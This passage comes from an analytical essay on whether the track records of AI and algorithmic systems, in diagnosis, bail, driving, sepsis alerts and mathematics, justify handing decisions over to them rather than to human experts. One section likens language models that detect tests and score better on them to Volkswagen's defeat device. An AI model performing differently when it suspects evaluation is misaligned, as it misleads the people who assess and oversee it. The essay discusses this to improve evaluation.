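| False alarms | 289 | 698 |
| All errors | 309 | 701 |

PERC misses 17 fewer clots than the doctors but raises about 410 more false alarms. The doctors therefore make fewer errors in total, but PERC does less harm if missing a clot is more than 24 times as bad as a false alarm. It may well be, since an untreated clot can kill.

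PERC clears far fewer people, so the table doesn't show that it is better at spotting clots. Sanders and colleagues think most of the differences they found between rules and doctors come from different thresholds for acting on a suspicion. A fairer test of skill would set both to the same rate of false alarms and then count the cases each misses. The Swedish trial comes close to this, since the group with AI had more of its cancers caught without more false alarms. Readers can prefer that result without weighing one kind of mistake against the other. None of the 46 comparisons that Sanders and colleagues collected had a rule that both missed a smaller proportion of cases and cleared more patients.

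Even in forecasting, the winner can depend on how the forecasts are scored. In the spring round on Metaculus, the professionals did better than the bots on 64 per cent of the questions. If the teams were equally likely to win each question, a split that uneven would happen only about 1 per cent of the time. But many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the average scores were nearly level. Somebody who stakes money on the forecasts should care more about the margins than the number of wins.

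### How many cases?

When the robot and the doctor judge the same patients, only the cases where one is right and the other wrong can show which is better. The earlier example of a hundred patients had 34 such cases, and the robot was right in 27. If the two were equally good, each of these cases would be like the toss of a fair coin, and a split at least as uneven as 27 to 7 would happen less than once in a thousand sets of 34 tosses. Statisticians call this calculation McNemar's test.

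The two overall scores are not enough to test whether a robot's lead over a doctor is due to luck. Suppose the robot gets 90 out of 100 patients right and the doctor gets 84 of the same patients right. If the robot was right about every patient the doctor got right, there are six patients on whom only one of them was right, and it was the robot each time. Luck alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 3 per cent of the time. If only the robot was right about 12 patients and only the doctor was right about six, the scores are still 90 and 84, but luck would produce a split at least that uneven about 24 per cent of the time. A company that publishes only the two percentages leaves out these counts, which its customers need to judge the robot's lead.

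A small test is weak evidence even when the gap is large. With 20 patients instead of 100, the 27-to-7 split would shrink to about 5 to 1, and six flips of a fair coin come out at least that uneven more than a fifth of the time.

Rare disasters need another method, because a test may not contain any. If a system's true failure rate is p, its chance of handling n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n cases with no failures, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If the surgery's system has renewed 600 prescriptions without a serious mistake, its rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as one in 200. For a surgery that renews 10,000 prescriptions a year, that would mean 50 serious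 mistakes a year.

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars were no worse than human drivers, a company would have to drive them 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. Showing that the cars were 20 per cent better than people, allowing for some deaths during the test, would take about 11 billion miles.

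Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had logged 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of September 2025. It calculated that its cars had been in 91 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same cities. That mileage is too small to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would have caused between one and two deaths over that distance, and an equally dangerous fleet would have had about one chance in four of causing none. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has therefore argued that it is too early to say whether the cars save lives. Serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so evidence about them builds up faster, and a drop of 91 per cent is hard to explain by chance.

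The dispute over Waymo's figures is mostly about how to count human drivers' crashes. Waymo has to report even minor contacts, but a person who scrapes a bumper often tells nobody. Waymo's researchers therefore raise the human figure for less serious crashes to allow for unreported ones, and the result depends on how many they assume there are. The assumption matters less for crashes that cause serious injuries, because the police usually attend them.

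A harder problem is that the average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, half asleep or texting. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2022) tried a stricter comparator, a computer model of a sober driver who always watches the road. In reconstructions of 16 fatal crashes, they substituted the model for the driver who had to react to someone else's mistake. The model avoided 10 of the crashes, and Waymo's system avoided 12. That difference is far too small to show that the system is better than an attentive person.

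A difference in claims could come from the cars as well as the drivers. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), working with the insurer Swiss Re, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims against human drivers and found 92 per cent fewer injury claims. When they compared Waymo only with people driving recent models, many of which can brake automatically, the figure was still 90 per cent, so newer cars explain very little of the gap.

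Whether the drunk drivers belong in the average depends on whom the robot replaces. If a city is deciding whether to let Waymo replace its licensed taxi drivers, it should compare Waymo with them. But it should compare Waymo with drunk drivers if the passengers would otherwise have driven home from a bar.

### Are the right answers known?

In many jobs, unlike driving, where a crash is obvious, the expert's own decision determines whether anyone learns the right answer. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of the Pennsylvania parole board in which interviewers rated prisoners' chances of staying out of trouble. Those ratings had almost no correlation with what happened over the next year (at most 0.06), while a formula using three facts about each prisoner reached 0.22.

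The formula looks better than the interviewers, though neither is impressive. But the board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 cases and released 84.7 per cent of the prisoners. The prisoners the interviewers considered the worst risks mostly stayed in prison, where they could not break parole and prove the interviewers right. The formula did not decide who was released, so the missing cases probably lowered its score less.

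In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail in New York City. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail, and is supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant won't come back to court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict that risk from the defendant's age, current charge and record. If the algorithm would release someone the judge jailed, nobody knows whether that person would have come back. The researchers tackled this problem, which computer scientists call selective labels, where "label" means the recorded right answer. They couldn't simply assume that jailed defendants resemble released ones with the same file, because the judge may have seen something in the courtroom that the file leaves out.

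The researchers used the differences between judges to avoid guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so a lenient judge and a strict one see similar defendants. Suppose the lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 and the strict judge releases 80. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour is on record, and let the algorithm jail the ten it ranks as riskiest. That leaves 80 released, and the researchers can compare how many of them missed court with how many of the strict judge's 80 did.

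The algorithm did better than the stricter judges in this test. In a broader simulation, which, unlike this test, filled in the missing outcomes from similar defendants, it could have cut crime, including missed court dates, by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no more crime. The comparison between judges is more trustworthy but narrower. It tests the algorithm's choice of whom else to jail, and can't test it on defendants whom even the most lenient judge jailed. It also assumes that lenient and strict judges are equally good at reading whatever the file leaves out.

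Medicine has the same gap. A woman whose mammogram looks normal doesn't get a biopsy, so if the reader missed a cancer, nobody finds out at the time. The Swedish researchers waited for missed cancers to become apparent, which takes years. That delay is one reason so many studies instead grade a machine against the opinion of a panel of experts.

A machine graded against expert opinion is marked wrong whenever it is right and the experts are not. Suppose a panel is right about 90 per cent of scans, a machine is right about 95 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. If each scan is simply normal or abnormal, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 86 per cent of cases. The machine would therefore be graded as 86 per cent accurate, although it is more accurate than the panel. A doctor who copied the panel exactly, mistakes included,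 would score 100 per cent.

Graders can also favour the machine. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of their 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias on at least two counts. The most common problem was that the people who settled the true diagnosis might already have known what the rule or the doctor had concluded. In other studies, the researchers used either the rule's or the doctor's judgement as part of the evidence for the correct diagnosis, which gave that judgement an unfair advantage.

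## Does a record still hold once the system is in use?

A track record describes one version of a system, working on certain cases for certain users. The system's validated domain is the kinds of case and setting in which its performance has been measured. Suppose the surgery's prescription system has an excellent record on adults renewing blood-pressure tablets. The surgery can reasonably rely on that record for the next such adult. The record is much weaker evidence about children, another surgery that keeps its notes differently, or a new version of the system.

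Bishop and Trout backed an untested use of the violence formula. Whether that was wise depends on how much performance drops outside the domain where a formula was validated, and the drop is sometimes large.

### From quiz clues to cancer treatment

After the quiz win, IBM took Watson into hospitals. IBM developed its cancer product, Watson for Oncology, with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The product read a patient's record and sorted possible treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended).

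Watson's quiz record was almost no evidence that it could recommend cancer treatments. A *Jeopardy!* clue has one right answer, and IBM's team could test Watson on thousands of old clues. Cancer treatment has no comparable set of known answers, because outcomes may take years to appear and nobody finds out how a patient would have done on the other drug. Luxton (2019), in *Should Watson Be Consulted for a Second Opinion?*, adds that health records have gaps and errors, and that many combinations of diagnosis and treatment have too few clinical trials to support a recommendation.

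Researchers therefore measured how often Watson agreed with local doctors. *Ethics of medical AI*, by Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, discusses two of these studies. In India, agreement ranged from 81 per cent for colon cancer to 96 per cent for lung cancer. In Thailand it was 83 per cent overall and 78 per cent for stomach cancer, partly because the Thai doctors preferred guidelines from outside the United States. The studies defined agreement generously, counting any case where the doctors' choice was anywhere in Watson's green or amber list.

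Di Nucci and colleagues distinguish strategic delegation, where the other party will do the job better, as with a plumber, from economic delegation, where handing over the job merely saves time or money, as with a cleaner. A high rate of agreement with doctors might support economic delegation, but it can't show that Watson chose better treatments than they did. On this evidence, Watson was never an expert robot in oncology.

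The product did badly in practice too. University of Texas auditors found that the MD Anderson Cancer Center had spent more than $62 million on its own Watson project, which it shelved. The auditors examined contracts and payments and did not judge the technology. In 2018 Ross and Swetlitz of the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. According to the documents, the developers had trained the system on a small number of invented patients instead of real ones.

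### An alarm that did worse at other hospitals

A system can also lose accuracy while doing the same task. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

Researchers usually grade such a model by the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Coin tosses would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, compared Epic's own figures for several of its models with the pooled results of outside studies:

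| What the model predicts | Epic's figure | Outside studies, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death (end-of-life care index) | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration model's average performance in use almost matched its record, so a record can still hold. But nobody could have told from Epic's column that this model would hold up, and even its results ranged from 0.63 to 0.85 between groups of patients. The sepsis model's results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in a single study. At the University of Michigan, a 2021 study found that the sepsis alarm caught a third of the patients who developed sepsis and that 12 per cent of its alerts were correct.

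One likely cause is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model could score well by repeating the doctor's suspicion. That also makes it a poor candidate for taking over from doctors, because if they stopped looking for sepsis themselves, the model would lose one of its useful inputs.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the first version in all four. But to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the alarm had to be set at a risk score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have caught fewer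 cases with Emory's setting.

Even if a model's skill stays the same, a larger share of its alarms will be false where the illness is rarer. Suppose it catches 60 per cent of septic patients and wrongly flags 6 per cent of the others. In a hospital where 40 patients in a thousand develop sepsis, it raises 24 correct alarms and about 58 false ones, so 29 per cent of its alarms are correct. In a hospital where only ten in a thousand develop it, the model raises 6 correct alarms and about 59 false ones. There, 9 per cent are correct, and staff would have good reason to start ignoring them.

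Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to check the model on its own patients. This means that a successful check validates the model only for that hospital, and the supplier's performance figure is at best a reason to run the check.

### Other people at the keyboard

Many published scores come from researchers who type a complete, tidy description of the case into the system, which members of the public don't do. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain and asked what might be wrong and where to go for help. When given the scenarios directly, language models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time, no better than people who looked for help however they normally would.

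Users left out important symptoms and missed correct suggestions in the machine's replies. Letting the machine decide would fix only the second problem, because someone would still have to tell it the symptoms.

Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, isolated the second problem. They entered the symptoms themselves and showed 600 people in Germany the resulting advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-assessment app. Each person judged, before and after seeing the advice, whether the case needed an ambulance, a doctor or only care at home. Correct judgements rose from 53.2 to 64.5 per cent with Ada, but went from 54.8 to 54.2 per cent with ChatGPT as it was in March 2024.

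Of the 170 people who started out wrong and then got correct advice from Ada, only 63 changed to the right answer, even though the symptoms had been entered correctly. But not following Ada's advice sometimes helped, since 21 of the 29 people who were right at first and then got bad advice kept their answer.

Two biology studies suggest that a model's own performance doesn't show how well novices will do with its help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on difficult computer-based problems as novices with only the internet, but the models alone often did better still. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 novices doing physical laboratory work. Only 5.2 per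 cent of those with language models finished the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6 per cent of those without. So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a useful benefit, but nothing in the models' excellent benchmark scores suggested a result like this.

### Asking the same question again

Millar and Kerr's definition requires an expert robot to perform consistently and, on average, better than human experts. Burgess's parole table was consistent because the same file always produced the same score. A language model's output depends partly on chance, so the model may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time.

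*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably models answer questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 families of four questions, each made by slightly varying the names, order or layout of one problem. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 86 per cent when a model had to get all four versions right four times each.

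Some drop is inevitable, because one error in sixteen tries now fails the whole family. If each try had an independent 3 per cent chance of error, a model would pass 0.97¹⁶, or 61 per cent, of the families. The real figure is far higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models in the study, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right on only some tries.

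Whether a result like this stops a system from being an expert robot depends on the job. For a patient whom the system will see once, the single-try score is the right measure. Consistency matters more when a job has many steps. An agent that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will complete a 20-step job without a mistake only 54 per cent of the time.

The comparison with people is also incomplete, because Kelly and colleagues had people answer one version of each question only once, rather than sixteen times. Those people were right 90.8 per cent of the time. The questions were also ones that some model had already failed, so we can learn little from the scores about how reliable the models are on everyday requests.

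On the exam, people did best on questions about pictures, where the models did worst, and were weakest on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. A manager who assumes a system is safe on cases that look easy to a human may therefore hand over the wrong ones.

The form of the answer also affects measured performance. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compares models' multiple-choice and free-text answers on cases where someone needs medical help. It concludes that part of the failure rate comes from the format. Neither format lets the model ask a question, hear the answer and think again, as a doctor or a chatbot user would. The paper calls for tests that script the patient's answers in advance.

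### When the system can tell it is a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the official laboratory test and ran the full pollution controls only during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would have made regulators more confident in a figure that did not reflect emissions on the road.

An AI system can cause the same problem without anyone planning it. A program that processes only X-rays has few clues that it is being tested, but a language model may detect that a case is suspiciously tidy or reads like an exam question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, from an expert panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

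Suppose a system is right in 95 per cent of the cases it identifies as tests and 80 per cent of the rest. If it recognises two thirds of the test cases, it will score 90 per cent on the test. In ordinary use, if it identifies no cases as tests, it will score 80 per cent. A larger test would not reveal this difference, because the extra cases would come from the same artificial setting. A hospital would do better to run the system on live cases, without letting it affect treatment, and compare the results with the test score.

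### What handing over does to the evidence

All these gaps exist on the day a hospital starts using a system. Others develop over time, because handing decisions to the system changes the people and the cases that produced the record.

The comparison with human doctors is the first part of the record to become outdated. While doctors still decide cases, the hospital can measure how well they do. Once the robot decides every case, there are no new human scores, and nobody knows how doctors would have handled this year's patients with this year's drugs.

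Doctors may get worse at working without AI once they have started using it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. It compares only examinations done without the AI, before and after the clinics introduced it. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards.

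Loss of skill is a plausible explanation but not the only one. The doctors may have been more rushed, because the clinics did 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, up from 795 in an equally long period before. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the patients examined without AI may have differed from the earlier ones. It would also be surprising if doctors who had each done more than 2,000 examinations lost that much skill in a few months.

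If the doctors' skills really are declining, patients lose nothing as long as the robot works and remains better than the doctors, but they lose a great deal when it breaks down. The decline also distorts any later comparison between the two. Suppose the robot still gets 90 cases in 100 right while the doctors have slipped from 70 to 60. The robot's lead has grown from 20 to 30 even though it hasn't improved, and a hospital that looks only at the lead will conclude that delegation is working better than before.

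Suppliers also replace their systems. "The Epic sepsis model" is the name of two different programs, and in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the first, whose record is much worse. Language models change faster. Kelly and colleagues had used one of Google's models in writing their exam, but had to leave it out of the results because Google withdrew it and sent requests for it to a newer model. On the same exam, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 49.7 per cent of the question families and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7 per cent, so the old record no longer describes the product, even though the version number barely changed. Settings also affect performance. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 63.1 per cent with little reasoning and 80.5 per cent with more, so a hospital that used less reasoning to save on computing could not expect the higher score.

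Another problem arises when everyone uses the same system. If doctors at 100 hospitals each have a 10 per cent chance of overlooking a rare illness, and their mistakes are independent, about ten hospitals will miss it. If all 100 hospitals instead use one robot, which has a 10 per cent chance of being unable to recognise the illness at all, the expected number of hospitals that miss it is still ten. But there is now a 90 per cent chance that none will miss it and a 10 per cent chance that every hospital will miss every case. If that happens, patients who go elsewhere for a second opinion will get the same wrong answer.

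Buying from different suppliers may help less than it seems to. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested failed on the same version, although they came from three companies. Models failed 78 tries at that version and 11 at the other three versions combined.

Engineers can at least correct a shared error everywhere at once, which nobody can do with the errors of 100 doctors. But somebody has to notice the error first, and when every hospital does the same thing, no hospital's results stand out.

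### Keeping the record current

Supporters of delegation can answer that a hospital should keep testing the robot after handing over decisions, which is a good answer to many of these problems. Suppose the hospital picks 100 of the robot's cases at random each month and finds out what the right decision was in each. If the robot's true success rate is still 90 per cent, it will get 80 or fewer right in only about one month in 500, so a result that bad is a clear warning. Small declines are harder to detect. The hospital would need roughly 1,500 cases to have a good chance of detecting a drop from 90 to 88 per cent.

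The hospital can have doctors decide a random sample of cases, because monitoring the robot alone doesn't show what people would have done. This also keeps the doctors in practice. If the robot gets good outcomes in 90 cases out of a hundred and doctors in 70, sending five cases in every hundred to a doctor means one fewer good outcome per hundred on average. Dawes's principle that clients should get the best available prediction counts against asking those patients to accept worse odds.

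A cheaper method is to have the doctors record their own decisions before they see the robot's, while the robot's decision takes effect. This works for diagnosis, where the correct answer often becomes known regardless of who decided, but it works badly for bail or a choice between treatments, because nobody sees what the other decision would have led to.

An old system can also serve as a baseline for its replacement. When the hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied switched to the second sepsis model, the first kept calculating scores in the background without triggering alerts. The researchers could therefore compare the two models on the same patients without putting anyone at risk.

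Updates need the same kind of test, and the overall score can hide new mistakes. A new version that gets 92 cases in 100 right instead of 90 may have fixed six of the old mistakes and made four new ones. The hospital should look at those four before it installs the update, in case they all involve children or all come from one ward. The hospital can rerun stored cases in an afternoon, but they won't show how well the new version works for this winter's patients or with what users actually type. That evidence comes only from use, and a supplier that releases a new version every few weeks may replace the system before a hospital has collected its 1,500 cases.

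## Do individual successes add anything to the statistics?

Millar and Kerr apparently count a single success as evidence of expertise when the robot is right, but not when the human is. If the two disagree and the hospital follows the robot, which turns out to be right, they write that we have "a bit of anecdotal evidence bolstering the empirical evidence" that the robot is an expert. If the hospital instead follows the human, who turns out to be right, they attribute the good result to moral luck.

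Anecdotal evidence here means single cases that people report because they are striking, without counting how many cases they chose from. One of the best-known examples in medicine is the case of a boy called Alex, which Meghan Holohan reported for the American television programme *Today* in September 2023. Alex had been in pain for three years and had seen 17 doctors. His mother typed the notes from his MRI scan into ChatGPT line by line and added details such as his refusal to sit cross-legged. ChatGPT suggested tethered cord syndrome, in which tissue keeps the spinal cord from moving freely. She joined a Facebook group for families with the condition, found stories that sounded like her son's, and took him to a new neurosurgeon, who looked at the scan and confirmed the diagnosis.

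ChatGPT helped this family, but a hospital deciding whether to let a system make diagnoses needs to know how much a case like this should change its opinion of the system.

### How far one success moves an estimate

Suppose that, before the first case, every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent seemed equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. After s successes in n cases, the estimated chance that the system will get the next case right is

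(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

One more case then changes the estimate as follows:

| Record so far | Estimate | After another success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.769 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 0.8992 | 0.8993 | 0.8983 |

So Millar and Kerr are right to call an individual success "a bit" of evidence. With a thousand cases on record, one more success moves the estimate by a hundredth of a percentage point. A failure moves it further because it is less expected, about five times as far in the first row and nine times in the second.

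The same thing happens when a hospital doesn't know which of two systems it has, one that is right in 90 per cent of cases or one that is right in 70 per cent. Suppose someone starts with even odds and checks a case drawn at random. If the system got it right, that favours the better system by only 9 to 7, so their confidence that the hospital has the better one should rise to 56 per cent. If the system got it wrong, that favours the worse system by 3 to 1, and their confidence should fall to 25 per cent.

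Small amounts of evidence do add up. Ten successes in ten randomly drawn cases would favour the better system by about 12 to 1. But this works only if nobody chooses which cases to add. Suppose a robot is right in 90 of its first 100 cases but only 70 of the next 100. If the staff add each new success to the record but forget the new failures, the recorded success rate will rise from 90 to 94 per cent (160 of 170 cases), even though the robot has got worse.

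### Successes picked for publicity

Suppliers choose which successes to publish on their websites. After a thousand uses, a system with a 90 per cent success rate and one with a 70 per cent success rate will each have produced hundreds to choose from. Either supplier could publish a success story, so the story isn't evidence that one system is better than the other.

Alex's case was no ordinary success, though, and one could argue that a weak system would hardly ever manage anything like it. Whether that helps depends on how many times people have used the system. Suppose a strong system would produce a success this striking once in 1,000 uses, and a weak system once in 10,000:

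| Number of uses | Chance of at least one, strong system | Chance of at least one, weak system | The story favours the strong system by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 9.6 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 6.6 to 1 |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 1 to 1 |

A striking success from a ward that has used a system a hundred times is therefore decent evidence. But millions of people were using ChatGPT in 2023, so almost anything it could do at all would have happened to somebody.

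At about that time, Barile and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 100 published children's cases in *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Large Language Model in Pediatric Case Studies* (2024). It failed to reach the correct diagnosis in 83 of them, and in 11 of those its answer was related to the right one but too broad. Journals publish cases like these because they are difficult, so the 17 per cent success rate is a poor guide to how ChatGPT would do with ordinary sick children. The study also did not test doctors on the same cases. At that rate, if a thousand families had typed in cases like these, about 170 would have received a correct diagnosis they could tell others about.

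The newer Microsoft system was right on 83 per cent of a different set of very hard cases. A thousand families using a system that good might have had 830 stories instead of 170, but each would read much like Alex's, so a reader who sees only one can't tell which kind of system it came from.

The 17 doctors aren't a fair comparison either, because ChatGPT had the notes from the scan. Alex's parents had started with a dentist because he was chewing on things, and the dentist had no spinal scan to look at. A doctor also settled the diagnosis in the end.

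### Was the human's success only luck?

In the earlier example of a hundred cases, only the robot was right in 27 and only the human in seven. Suppose we know that one of them is right 90 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent, but not which is which. A randomly drawn case in which only the robot was right favours the robot as the better performer by 27 to 7, and one in which only the human was right favours the human just as strongly.

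When the robot and the human disagree, a win for either is equally strong evidence that the winner performs better. If the count already stands at 27 to 7, the next disagreement will make it 28 to 7 or 27 to 8, and neither result should change anybody's mind.

The best defence of Millar and Kerr is that they are answering two different questions. When they call the human's success luck, they are judging the decision to overrule the robot by what people knew at the time. They also grant that when the human turns out to be right, the case may be a legitimate example of human expertise outperforming the robot's, so on this reading a lucky win can still be included in the statistics.

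This defence works, but if a good outcome can't justify the doctor's decision afterwards, it can't add to the justification for following the robot either. The robot's success can strengthen only the record, which should also include the human's success.

People should count individual successes before attributing them to luck. In the example, a doctor who overruled the robot in randomly chosen disagreements would be right in 7 out of 34, or 21 per cent. If a doctor has overruled the robot six times and been right every time, the probability of doing so by luck is about 1 in 13,000. A hospital that dismissed each success as luck would overlook the possibility that this doctor might be noticing something. It should still ask how the doctor came to its attention. If 13,000 doctors have each overruled the robot six times, about one can be expected to have a perfect score by chance, and people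 are more likely to talk about that doctor than the others.

### What a single result can prove

If the claim is only that a system can do something, a single checked result proves it. In *About FrontierMath* (2026), the research group Epoch AI writes that, in this sense, AI's contributions to research mathematics "function as an existence proof".

The most famous example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, settled it on 20 November 2026, working with the company's internal Claude models. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic had an incentive to publicise this result and not its failures, but the proof would be just as correct if Claude had first failed at a million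 other problems.

This success shows that Claude could find such a proof with a mathematician guiding the approach. It doesn't show how often the two would succeed with other problems, or what Claude would have done alone.

Alex's diagnosis is much weaker evidence, even of ability, than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody arrives at by picking steps at random. A diagnosis can be right by accident. A program that picked one of 1,000 conditions at random for each of a million patients would be right about 1,000 times.

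How reliable a system has to be also depends on whether its answers can be checked. For the First Proof project, mathematicians set AI systems ten research problems. The news site The Sociable reports that in the first round, early in 2026, systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up when experts reviewed them. Anyone who trusted the systems' confidence would have accepted eight bad proofs. OpenAI then tried the problems with a newer model and reported in *First Proof submissions* (2026) that it considered at least five of its ten attempts likely to be correct. It had also been confident in a sixth until experts examined it.

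A mathematician with a proof checker can use a system that fails 19 times out of 20, because the checker rejects the failures. The system then has no authority to decide what is true. Alex's mother had a similar safeguard, since a neurosurgeon could compare ChatGPT's suggestion with the scan. In the emergencies that Millar and Kerr have in mind, there is no time to check the answer, so the system's success rate matters far more than proof that it can sometimes be brilliant.

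### Counting the attempts

An anecdote becomes a statistic when somebody counts the attempts behind it. OpenAI's mathematical results went through this change in about two months.

In the summer of 2026, the company announced solutions to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. It had spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that there was no news of how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. One participant in a discussion on the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1 to 5 per cent of the conjectures it tried.

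On 6 October, the company released a much larger set of results from an internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised statistics on the number of problems attempted, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gives the figure as about 4,000. The 722 papers dealt with 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, broke these down, and their percentages give roughly the following:

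| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of the 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported result | 372 | 9% |
| A full solution | 234 | 6% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof by 10 October | 156 | 4% |

These figures are impressive for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. They also show how much the success rate depends on what people agree to count. By the same date, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

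The rate also depends on the problems. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement had reported a rate of 45 per cent. The most striking result in the October release, a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from the company's standard procedure. It probably took far more computing than the average result, which took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. It was therefore a poor guide to the other 371 results, although it was the one people were most likely to remember.

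Other counts give quite different success rates. MICDE's *Scientific Challenge Atlas* (2026), from a research institute at the University of Michigan, mentions an effort that resolved nine of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, or 2.5 per cent, for a few hundred dollars a problem. Johnson reported in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that four AI systems together received passing grades on seven of ten problems in the second round of First Proof. Someone who bought only one of those systems could get a much lower success rate. If each system had solved 26 per cent of the problems, independently of the others, the four together would be expected to solve seven in ten.

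djbinder started from the problems instead of the attempts. He or she ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the 100 most discussed had been resolved within six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. This is a good answer to anybody who suspects that companies are advertising a few easy wins, because no company chose the list.

Solving 32 of the 100 problems doesn't establish a success rate per attempt, because the count leaves out how many attempts were made. If AI systems had tried each problem once, the rate would be 32 per cent. If they had made 10,000 attempts, it would be 0.32 per cent. The count also leaves out the resources spent on failures and combines the work of different systems and the people who used them. Famous problems probably attract more effort than obscure ones, so the share solved could be quite different further down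 the list. A student choosing a research topic should take the count very seriously, but it is much less useful to somebody deciding whether to trust the next unchecked proof from a particular model.

Even the number of solved problems can be misleading. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 Erdős problems changed from "open" to "solved" on the main public list between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier and nobody had updated the list. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a research note from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calls the rate of solving problems on existing lists a "crude metric" for this kind of progress.

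### What single cases are good for

Medicine has a long tradition of publishing single cases. In *In Defense of Case Reports and Case Series* (2001), the epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke argued that case reports are very good at picking up new things, such as unknown diseases and unexpected side effects. A trial can count only the outcomes its designers thought to measure.

In 1961 the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote a short letter to *The Lancet* about thalidomide, a drug that doctors were giving to pregnant women. He had seen severe abnormalities in almost 20 per cent of the babies whose mothers had taken it. Although this was only one doctor's experience, his letter also gave the normal rate of abnormalities, about 1.5 per cent, so readers could compare the two.

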